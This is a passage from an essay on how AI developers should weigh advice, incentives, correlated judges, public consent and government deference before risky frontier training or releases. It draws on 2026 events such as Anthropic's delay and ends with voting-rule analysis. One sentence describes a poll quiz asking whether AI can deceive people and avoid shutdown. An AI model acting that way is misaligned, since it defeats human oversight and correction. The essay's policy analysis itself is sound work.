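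The result assumes that nobody can check the advice and that the adviser has no reputation to lose. Neither assumption fully holds for AI companies. Evaluators can sometimes check the companies' claims, so those claims may be somewhat more informative than the model implies.

### The statements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, along with Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured partly by how well a model predicts text.

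Most of OpenAI's post is cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, because a company can propose a limit without keeping to one. But the post also mentions two actions that go against OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and it has decided to publish commercially sensitive figures on its progress.

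A developer should give Altman's call for limits only modest weight, even though it also seems to go against his inclinations. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he says he loves technological acceleration and that supporting limits is "not a natural position for me". But OpenAI wants shared standards partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and a company that has just paused would benefit from them.

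Anthropic took action by delaying its model, and Amodei says the delay was a significant sacrifice. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that better protect its weights from theft.

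Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. It kept selling new models during the delay, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. This is a good reason to doubt how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, but a weaker reason to doubt that the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

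Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much the company gave up by delaying either. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. In any case, the company had made its decision more than a month earlier, without knowing how investors would react.

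Suppose a rival is 80% confident that it should start a comparable training run immediately, without further security work. If Anthropic had business reasons half the time to delay, its decision to delay lowers the rival's confidence to 75%. If its business reasons favoured going ahead, as they might for a company about to sell shares, the rival's confidence falls to 63%. The dispute over Anthropic's motives therefore affects the rival's confidence by about 12 percentage points, and neither result would stop the rival by itself. A rival that already took the October filing into account shouldn't lower its confidence again because of the essay.

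The delay is much stronger evidence about when to train than about whether to train at all. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic plans to train the model once its preparations are complete. A rival could reasonably conclude that it should spend six weeks on its own security, but not that Anthropic considers such training runs a mistake.

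### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them, for example by keeping out new competitors. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly made this charge against Anthropic. In October 2025, according to Albergotti, he accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

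Sacks renewed his criticism after Amodei's September essay. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He says they need neither a suspension of antitrust law, which he thinks would let them form a cartel, nor an approval process that overrides product liability. He adds that caution is good business after the Hugging Face attack, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers want reliable models.

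Critics said much the same on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who argues that rules for frontier labs would let companies with large legal teams shut out everyone else. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a startup can't, while liability grows with the harm a product does.

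Amodei has answered part of this. In the November essay, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. This position is against Anthropic's interest and makes the charge that the company wants regulation to protect itself from lawsuits less plausible. The six-week delay also partly meets Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for permission.

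The proposed law could still suit Anthropic. It would require frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days. A longer wait would hurt Anthropic less if every frontier lab had to observe it than if Anthropic adopted it alone. That is a possible motive, but it is also an ordinary reason to want a common rule, and the proposal alone can't show which is at work.

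People who know Anthropic disagree less about its sincerity than one might expect. Albergotti concludes, from years of weighing corporate claims, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. A developer should probably partly discount Anthropic's restraint, rather than treat it as pure conscience or pure marketing.

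Even if Sacks is right about the motive, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. If Anthropic would issue the warning whether or not a danger existed, the warning is no evidence either way. To use it as evidence of safety, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic is more likely to issue it when there is no danger.

His argument about liability gives restraint some extra weight as evidence that the step is bad, even though the lab's motive may be selfish. The earlier discount assumed that a lab's business reasons are unrelated to whether the step is good, but fear of lawsuits should be stronger when a model is dangerous. Suppose business reasons lead the lab to hold back 60% of the time when the step is bad and 40% when it is good. Restraint then has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.58, or 1.52, instead of 1.31.

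### Nvidia's dissent

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has been among the most prominent opponents of a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS News in September that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He also said that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe and that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero.

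Nvidia has a clear interest in speed, because a lab that trains less spends less on chips. The Korea Times' *A handshake with Jensen* (2026) reports that under Huang the company also took stakes in startups and cloud providers that buy its products, and guaranteed their data-centre deals. If those customers slowed down, Nvidia could lose both sales and investments. Huang owns about 3.6% of Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). He insists that the company is financing genuine demand.

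Huang would probably favour speed whether or not a given training run was dangerous, so his support is weak evidence that the run is safe, though this doesn't show that he is wrong. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he advised labs in August to pace themselves if they felt out of control, which went slightly against his interest. A developer might give that advice more weight than his later statement, although it was only conditional.

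A developer has to discount warnings and reassurances for self-interest by the same rule. Someone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because regulation might help its business, but accepts Nvidia's reassurance without considering its interest in selling chips, is choosing whom to believe based on what they conclude. The developer also stands to gain from the step it is considering, so it should discount its own judgment too, because its 80% confidence may already include some wishful thinking.

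### Judges who share sources

Two judges with no private interest can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. Suppose n judges estimate how good a step is, each estimate has an error with variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 they are identical. The average of the estimates has variance:

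σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of the judges' average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² between different judges, divided by n², which equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't change, so the variance can't fall below ρσ² however many judges contribute.

The table applies the formula to four groups, with invented values. The last column gives the number of independent judges with σ = 1 whose average would be equally accurate.

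| Group | σ | ρ | Variance of the average | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 labs | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 50 labs | 1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 20 academics | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 members of the public | 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

Five labs provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent labs, and adding another forty-five barely changes that. The twenty academics are individually less accurate, but together they provide more evidence than the labs because they share fewer mistakes. A thousand people who mostly rely on the same news provide about half as much evidence as one independent lab, though they may still deserve a say because they will live with the result.

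The developer therefore gains more from adding a different kind of judge than another of the same kind. A sixth lab would add the equivalent of only 0.03 of an independent judge to the five, while an equally accurate judge whose errors were unrelated to the labs' would add a whole one. The developer can lose more information by leaving out a small group with unusual sources than by leaving out dozens of organisations that all read the same reports.

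Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) showed that a majority can still be right more often than a single voter when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. Ladha argued that this gives free speech a practical value, because people who hear different arguments are less likely to share the same errors.

AI developers are prone to the same mistakes for many reasons. They use the same benchmarks, so a flawed test can mislead all of them. They also share evaluators such as METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies cite the same METR finding, a developer has only one investigation to consider. Staff also take their assumptions with them when they move between labs, as Anthropic's founders presumably did when they left OpenAI.

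Funding can link groups that look separate. Townhall reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the donations of the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, supports several groups that publicised a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over AI risk. The column treats the shared funding as evidence of a campaign, though a simpler possibility is that donors fund people who already agree with them. In either case, a developer should expect these groups' judgments to overlap. Nvidia's stakes in its customers are a similar link on the other side of the argument.

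Public endorsements are especially easy to overcount. Berkowitz reports that on 12 September, Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, all endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within nine hours of its publication. These three were responding to Amodei, so the four lab leaders' agreement is weaker evidence than four separate investigations that all found a danger. It still means something, since each of the three could have objected or stayed silent.

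At least one endorsement seems to have required little sacrifice from the endorser's company. Google has released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis may have sincerely praised an essay about holding back and still think these releases are safe, but his praise isn't enough for a developer to count Google as holding back.

A developer can rarely measure ρ directly, but it can check whether judges' past predictions missed in the same direction. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, which suggests that even groups with different training can make the same mistake. We can't estimate a correlation from one case, but this one makes independence a poor default assumption.

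### Bias that numbers don't remove

Correlated errors may be too high on one occasion and too low on the next. A bias pushes in the same direction every time, and adding judges who all have it doesn't reduce it. If every judge's estimate is too high by β on average, the expected squared error of their combined estimate is:

β² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose β is 0.5 because every lab hopes to profit from a release. The bias adds 0.25 to the squared error whether there are five labs or five hundred. Even if the labs' other errors were completely independent, adding more labs would make their combined estimate more precise but leave it too optimistic. A hundred safety organisations with the opposite bias would have the same problem.

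A developer that knows the size of an adviser's bias can subtract it. Usually it has only a rough idea, so it also needs an adviser with the opposite bias. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's approach to two advisers in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). They found that consulting a second adviser never helps when both are biased in the same direction, but always helps when their biases are opposed. The advisers in their model know the truth perfectly, which nobody in AI does, so "always" is too strong for real cases.

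The result still helps a lab decide whom to ask next. A lab considering a release will learn little from a second lab that wants to sell similar products. It should ask a safety organisation that can examine the same evidence, and let each side respond to the other. Their biases may not cancel out, because one could easily be larger than the other. But if both sides agree that a step is safe, or that it is dangerous, neither side's interests can easily explain the agreement.

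## What say the public and governments should have

Even if a lab and its strongest critics agree that a release is safe, nearly everyone who would bear the risk will have had no part in the decision. Polls add little evidence about the risk, because most people rely on the same news. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a moral reason for a larger electorate, which doesn't depend on how much the extra voters know. They write that in their example of three actors and millions of objectors, a vote among everyone affected "might seem morally preferable", but they don't explain why. Political philosophers have tried to, and their arguments support counting people as an authority over the decision rather than as evidence about the risk.

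### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Their main illustration comes from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some places a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if the United States were well governed and its people backed him, the people harmed in other countries would have no vote. An AI company in California is in a similar position, since most of the people its models might harm live abroad.

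The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern version of the principle, applied it to governments. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend it to companies and other organisations. That seems right for catastrophic risks, because a dangerous model would harm people just as much whoever released it.

It is hard to say who is affected by a decision, because that depends on what is decided. If a company releases a model, the whole world may feel the effects, but if it cancels the release, perhaps only its staff, investors and customers will. So nobody can list the affected people until the decision is made, yet the principle gives them the decision. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues for a broad reading that includes anyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. Goodin (2011),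 in *Democratically Binding*, accepts the consequence that ideally everyone in the world would have a vote on everything, though he concedes that this may be politically impossible.

He also argues that including people with no stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and cancel each other out. This is true only if the affected voters are numerous or nearly unanimous. If three affected people split two to one, and a hundred people with no stake vote by coin toss, the affected majority gets its way only 54% of the time. The problem disappears for a step that might endanger billions of people, since almost everyone has a stake.

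Dahl worried that the principle gives more say to people who are more affected. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several ways to weight votes, including by how much a decision affects each voter's interests. Weighting would matter for a model that threatens only some jobs, but much less for a risk of human extinction, because everyone could lose their life.

Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision could badly harm people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate whether they should have some. A developer can use the principle this way without accepting a world electorate.

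### Why knowing best isn't enough

A developer does not gain the right to decide for the public just by understanding its model far better than they do. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A lab that exposes the public to a risk is more like a doctor who medicates a town's water supply because she is sure the drug will help.

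The comparison is imperfect because Estlund writes about the state's power to command and punish people, whereas a lab that releases a model commands nobody. But people can't opt out of a catastrophe either, so the lab still needs a justification other than being right.

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argues that expertise can justify political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. This includes people who are mistaken, but not those who are crazy or vicious. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a ruling majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but said that some bosses can be legitimate and that "because I know best" isn't enough to make a boss legitimate. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*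 (2006) that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us".

Caplan is right that numbers alone don't settle much, and Estlund's theory partly agrees with him. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election, since everyone would be equal in having no influence. Estlund thinks a decision binds people when it comes from a procedure that they could reasonably accept and that tends to get things right. His model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes a convicted prisoner is innocent still shouldn't release him, because the trial was a careful way of finding out whether he was guilty, even if it reached the wrong verdict this time.

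On this view a developer isn't obliged to obey the latest poll, because a poll has none of a trial's safeguards. It also can't dismiss the public by citing its own expertise. The earlier case for letting less informed voters abstain was about accuracy, so it can't show who has the right to decide. A developer would also struggle to prove its expertise. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. AI catastrophes seem to be a clear example, since nobody has a record of predicting them.

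Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the training of superintelligence, though a company might claim that people have already consented by using its products. Locke made a similar argument about the state, that people consent to its authority by enjoying its benefits. Estlund rejects Locke's argument because consent is supposed to let people choose, and nobody can choose something without realising it.

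He also raises the possibility, more helpful to a company, that a refusal doesn't count in some circumstances, just as consent given under threat doesn't count. A lab might argue that refusing its model would be wrong because the model will cure diseases, but that assumes the model is safe, which the people refusing often dispute.

### People who can't vote yet

The people with the most to lose from extinction, or the most to gain from a cure for ageing, may not have been born yet. Goodin accepts that the all-affected principle covers their interests. Like children, they can't vote now, but parents can usually speak for their children, and he doubts that anyone could speak for people in the distant future. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years later (Goodin says 256, but ten doublings give 1,024). Each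 of those descendants has 1,024 ancestors in the person's own generation, so nobody in particular feels responsible for them.

Goodin would instead write duties to future people into law, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when the state breaks them. He thinks a majority that ignores these duties acts undemocratically, even if it follows every voting rule. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, defends the principle differently, arguing that present people can't affect those who live several generations later. One familiar reason for thinking so is that today's choices change who will be born, so no particular future person is better or worse off. This reason gives little reassurance about a step that might lead to nobody being born.

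This objection weakens a public vote for or against a training run, because a majority can't accept the risk of extinction or turn down the benefits on behalf of future generations. But it doesn't strengthen the developer's own claim to decide, because future people haven't chosen the developer either.

### What the polls found

Opinion also changes with the question and with what people know. The largest survey specifically about superhuman AI is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), carried out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Most other polls ask about the pace of AI in general. They include Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov's poll for The Economist (2026), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The most recent is an AP-NORC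 poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) dates it to late September.

| Source | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
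| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026, US adults | Is AI advancing too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 US adults | Should AI development stop, slow down or continue? | Most want it slower; very few want it to stop |
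| Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

The two figures of 64% measure different things. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be content with a six-month delay. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% in the Bryson Gillette survey into 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it is safe and controllable. If everyone accepted that confirmation, support for development would rise from 16% to 50%. Much of the opposition therefore depends on beliefs about risk that evidence could change.

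Respondents could also support several policies at once. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause. Of the respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was that group's most popular option, so some of them must have supported both. A company or campaigner that reports only one of these answers can make the public seem much more decided than it is.

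People taking the survey read a description of superhuman AI before answering questions about it. The description mentioned benefits and risks, along with many researchers' view that such AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. That is better than asking people about a term they have never heard, but a description that stressed medical research might have produced different answers.

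Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted either no superhuman AI or proof of safety first, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test partly explains this gap, because it asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who follow news about AI's dangers would do well on such questions. Respondents who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favour. Counting only informed people could therefore make the result more or less cautious, depending on who counts as informed.

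Leaving out the low scorers would raise the overall result only from 64% to about 66%, because they are just 15% of the sample. Removing less informed people matters much more in a small group, like the academics in the earlier vote on a model release, than in a national poll.

### Risk and consent

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Under their Statement on Superintelligence, the ban could end only once there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, has collected more than 71,000 signatures for it.

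The two conditions match the two reasons for counting someone. Scientific consensus would be evidence that the step is safe, and public buy-in would show that people accept it. A developer could meet one condition without the other, because scientists might agree that a system is controllable while most people object to living under it, or the public might welcome a system that scientists think is dangerous.

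The signatures are weak evidence on both points. The signers chose to sign, so they don't represent the public, and most people who didn't sign have probably never seen the statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that companies are developing this technology without broad public consent. The institute's poll supports that claim much better than the signatures do.

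Polls are better at showing that consent is missing than at supplying it. If most of a representative sample say they don't want superhuman AI without proof of safety, a company can't honestly claim that Americans have agreed to it. But if 60% had said that companies should go ahead, that wouldn't have amounted to consent, because the people in the sample weren't making a decision, had no chance to hear objections, and had no authority to accept a risk for the other 40% or for other countries.

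More deliberation could help. In a deliberative poll, organisers give a random sample of people balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then ask their opinions again. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in 2023 with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but they asked how chatbots should behave, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. An assembly on that second question would produce better evidence of what people would accept than any of the polls above, although its conclusions would still only be advisory.

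### Who chooses which public to ask

Meta also sponsored that forum and remained free to ignore its conclusions. A developer that chooses which public to consult, what to ask and what to do with the answer has given up very little control. Goodin notes that someone has to settle who may vote and who sets the agenda before anyone counts votes, and those choices can decide the result.

A company could find support for either fast development or a slowdown, without reporting a false number, by choosing whom to survey. To show support for fast development, it could survey people who work in AI or its own daily users. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of people who work in AI and 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development, and the company's users might answer similarly. To show a mandate for a slowdown, it could survey Democrats, 76% of whom told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast,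 compared with 54% of Republicans, according to Pointer.

The developer can reduce this problem by having an independent body draw a random sample and write the question, and by saying in advance what each result would change. If it won't commit to changing anything, the poll is only market research and gives the public no say. The sample should include people outside the United States, since none of the five polls did.

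The public may not want to decide such questions directly. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations and national regulators, and technology companies came fourth. The Future of Life Institute reports that around half of US adults favour scientific organisations, counting international and independent ones together. That is well short of the wide acceptance Estlund asks for, but scientific organisations are closer to it than technology companies.

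### The Ellsberg case

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers suggests that counting more people does not always favour restraint. Bostrom and colleagues raise the leak as a difficulty for their own principle, and reply that the principle may not forbid it if outsiders count too. As an invented example, if ten officials with access opposed a leak by nine to one, and 60 out of 100 other citizens supported it, the combined vote would be 61 to 49 in favour.

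The other citizens also had a special claim to be heard, because their government was fighting the war in their name and could send them or their sons to it. The officials knew more about the war but belonged to the institutions the papers embarrassed. Counting only the officials would have given the decision to the people with the strongest reasons to keep the papers secret.

An employee of an AI company could face a similar choice about whether to publish evidence of a danger that managers want to keep quiet. Most colleagues might oppose publication while most of the public would want to know. The public might also want labs to release a product they are holding back. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and CBS News found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. A developer that includes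 the public in its count should expect the public to favour action in some cases, and should still count the public's views in those cases.

Ellsberg couldn't have held the larger vote without revealing the papers. He could only guess the result, and someone who already wants to leak a document can easily imagine a supportive public. An employee can test that guess by first taking the evidence to a regulator or an evaluator with the right to see it.

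### Deferring to governments

Few developers could arrange a fair vote of everyone affected, but governments already claim to act for large numbers of those people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors should defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. An advantage of this norm is that people often accept such institutions already. The institution can also be an agreement among the actors themselves. After two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice about them.

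Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law may only move the curse from companies to countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. Suppose five governments could each permit a bad step (V* = −1), and each makes the same kind of errors as the actors in the basic model. The chance that at least one permits it is 58%, the same as for five companies. Even if every company obeyed its own country's law, the step would still happen too often.

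The other limit is that the institution may be biased. Ellsberg's case shows this too, since the secrecy laws he broke also protected officials from criticism. If he had followed a norm of obeying the law, he would have stayed silent. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, and a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

Both limits apply to AI at the end of 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), evaluate them and, where necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission therefore has real authority over what companies sell in Europe. But a company doesn't need its approval before training a model, and a company that did no business in Europe could largely ignore it.

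American states have mostly asked for openness. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law gives outsiders more evidence, but it doesn't require a state official to approve a release. Pointer reports that major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. It is worth something when a company keeps that promise, but the promise doesn't give the public or the government the power to stop the company.

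President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. A government caught in the curse between nations would reason this way. Critics of a ban make the same point. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The warning may be correct, and it is a reason to seek an agreement between countries, but it doesn't show that any particular training run is safe.

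### What it means when nobody has banned a step

Legislatures fail to act for many reasons, so a developer can't conclude that a step is acceptable just because the government hasn't forbidden it. Pointer reports that by October members of both parties had proposed laws on AI, but none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections.

Suppose a legislature has a 5% chance of banning a dangerous step in time and a 1% chance of wrongly banning a safe one (both numbers are invented). The absence of a ban is then 1.04 times as likely if the step is safe as if it is dangerous (0.99/0.95). A developer that was 80% confident the step was safe would become 80.7% confident. Approval from a regulator that had tested the model would be much better evidence, because the regulator would have had a real chance of finding a problem.

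The absence of a ban does not amount to consent either. An elected president has a strong claim to decide whether the federal government should restrain AI companies, and he may be entitled to decide that it shouldn't. But that decision means only that the government won't stop the step. The company is still free to decline it and is responsible for its own choice. The president also doesn't represent people in other countries, and it is doubtful how far his decision reflects what Americans want, since 67% of them disapproved of his handling of AI in an AP-NORC poll.

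The best objection to giving the public a say is that free societies normally let people do whatever the law doesn't forbid. A bakery can sell a new loaf without asking the public first. This works well when the law can deal with harm afterwards, by making the bakery pay compensation or close, but badly when a mistake could kill the people who would sue. For an ordinary product, a developer can reasonably treat the absence of a ban as permission. It has less reason to do so the further the possible harm goes beyond what anyone could repair.

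### A vote, a veto, consultation or a legal process

People can have a say in a decision without having a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds of influence, such as the right to speak at a public meeting or a rule requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. The table compares four possibilities for AI.

| Form of say | What affected people can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
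| Vote | Approve or reject the step by majority | Future people can't take part, and a majority can endanger a minority |
| Veto | Stop the step alone | One mistaken refusal blocks a good step |
| Duty to consult | State objections and get an answer | The developer can go ahead anyway |
| Binding legal process | Have a public body hear the case and decide | The body may be slow or biased, and its power stops at the border |

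Goodin argues that democracy itself limits what a majority may do, even though a vote seems the most democratic option. The reasons for counting people's votes are also reasons to protect their lives, so a majority can't simply vote a minority's lives away. He also notes that democracies can use rules other than a simple majority. A supermajority may be better for very large decisions, such as changing a constitution, and a legislature may let a minority force a recorded vote so that members have to answer for their choices.

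A developer could adapt that minority rule. An independent body could draw a random panel of 200 people, and the company could promise that if 50 of them object after hearing both sides, it will publish its safety case (its argument that the risk is acceptable) and wait 30 days. The objectors could delay the release but couldn't block it, which would give consultation some force while avoiding most of the harm of a veto. This would suit steps the company can reverse, such as offering a model that runs on its own servers.

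For a step that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a binding legal process is the best of the four. It comes closest to Estlund's jury, because both sides present evidence, the people deciding don't profit from the result, and the decision holds even when one side thinks it is wrong. It can also represent people who can't vote, if the law gives the deciding body a duty to future generations. Its power would have to extend across borders to escape the curse between nations, so countries with frontier developers would need to agree on it.

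No such process exists yet for the largest training runs. Until one does, a developer can ask outsiders to hear its case and its critics' case and say whether they would permit the step. Their answer doesn't legally bind the company, so the company should promise beforehand to publish it. If they say they would refuse, the company can't justify going ahead by saying that nobody had the power to stop it.

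## Combining the judgments and testing the result

A developer that has chosen and weighed its judges still needs a rule for turning their judgments into a decision. Suppose five judges each approve of a step or object to it, are right 70% of the time, and make independent mistakes. The table shows what happens as the developer requires more approvals.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad step happens | Chance of missing a good step |
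|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.2% | 83% |

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out which of these bars is best for an organisation that accepts or rejects projects. Suppose its judges are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one. A simple majority is then best if a project picked without review would break even on average. The bar should be higher if such a project would lose money on average, and lower if it would make money.

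Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, but the harm if it is bad would be four times the benefit if it is good. Taking it would do harm on average. With the five judges in the table, the best rule is then to go ahead only if at least four approve. Requiring all five becomes the best rule only when a wrong "go" is about 13 times as bad as a wrong "hold". With twenty-five such judges, unanimity is best only when a wrong "go" is about 290 million times as bad. Someone might claim a ratio like that for human extinction, but the figure also assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently.

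A simple majority suits judges who are about equally accurate, or whose accuracy the developer can't tell apart, when both kinds of mistake are about equally serious. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic judge can't decide the result. It also captures most of what the group knows. According to *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list post about the basic model, a majority vote halves the losses that remain when actors only raise their own thresholds. Sharing their numerical estimates reduces the losses slightly more.

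A weighted sum suits judges who differ in accuracy, if the developer has some basis for the weights. The developer adds up the log-odds weights of the judges on one side, subtracts those of the judges on the other, and compares the result with a threshold that depends on the stakes.

### Margins instead of percentages

Four approvals out of five was the best bar above, but requiring the same 80% from a panel of twenty-five would be too strict. A good step would get the necessary twenty approvals only 19% of the time. Requiring fourteen would be much better, because a good step would then pass 96% of the time and a bad one 0.6% of the time.

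Four to one and fourteen to eleven are both margins of three. The philosopher Christian List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, explains why the margin matters. If judges are independent and each is right with probability p, an approval and an objection cancel out. A majority with a margin of m therefore has a likelihood ratio of:

(p / (1 − p))^m

The formula doesn't include the size of the group, so a vote of 507 to 493, which has a margin of 14, is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0.

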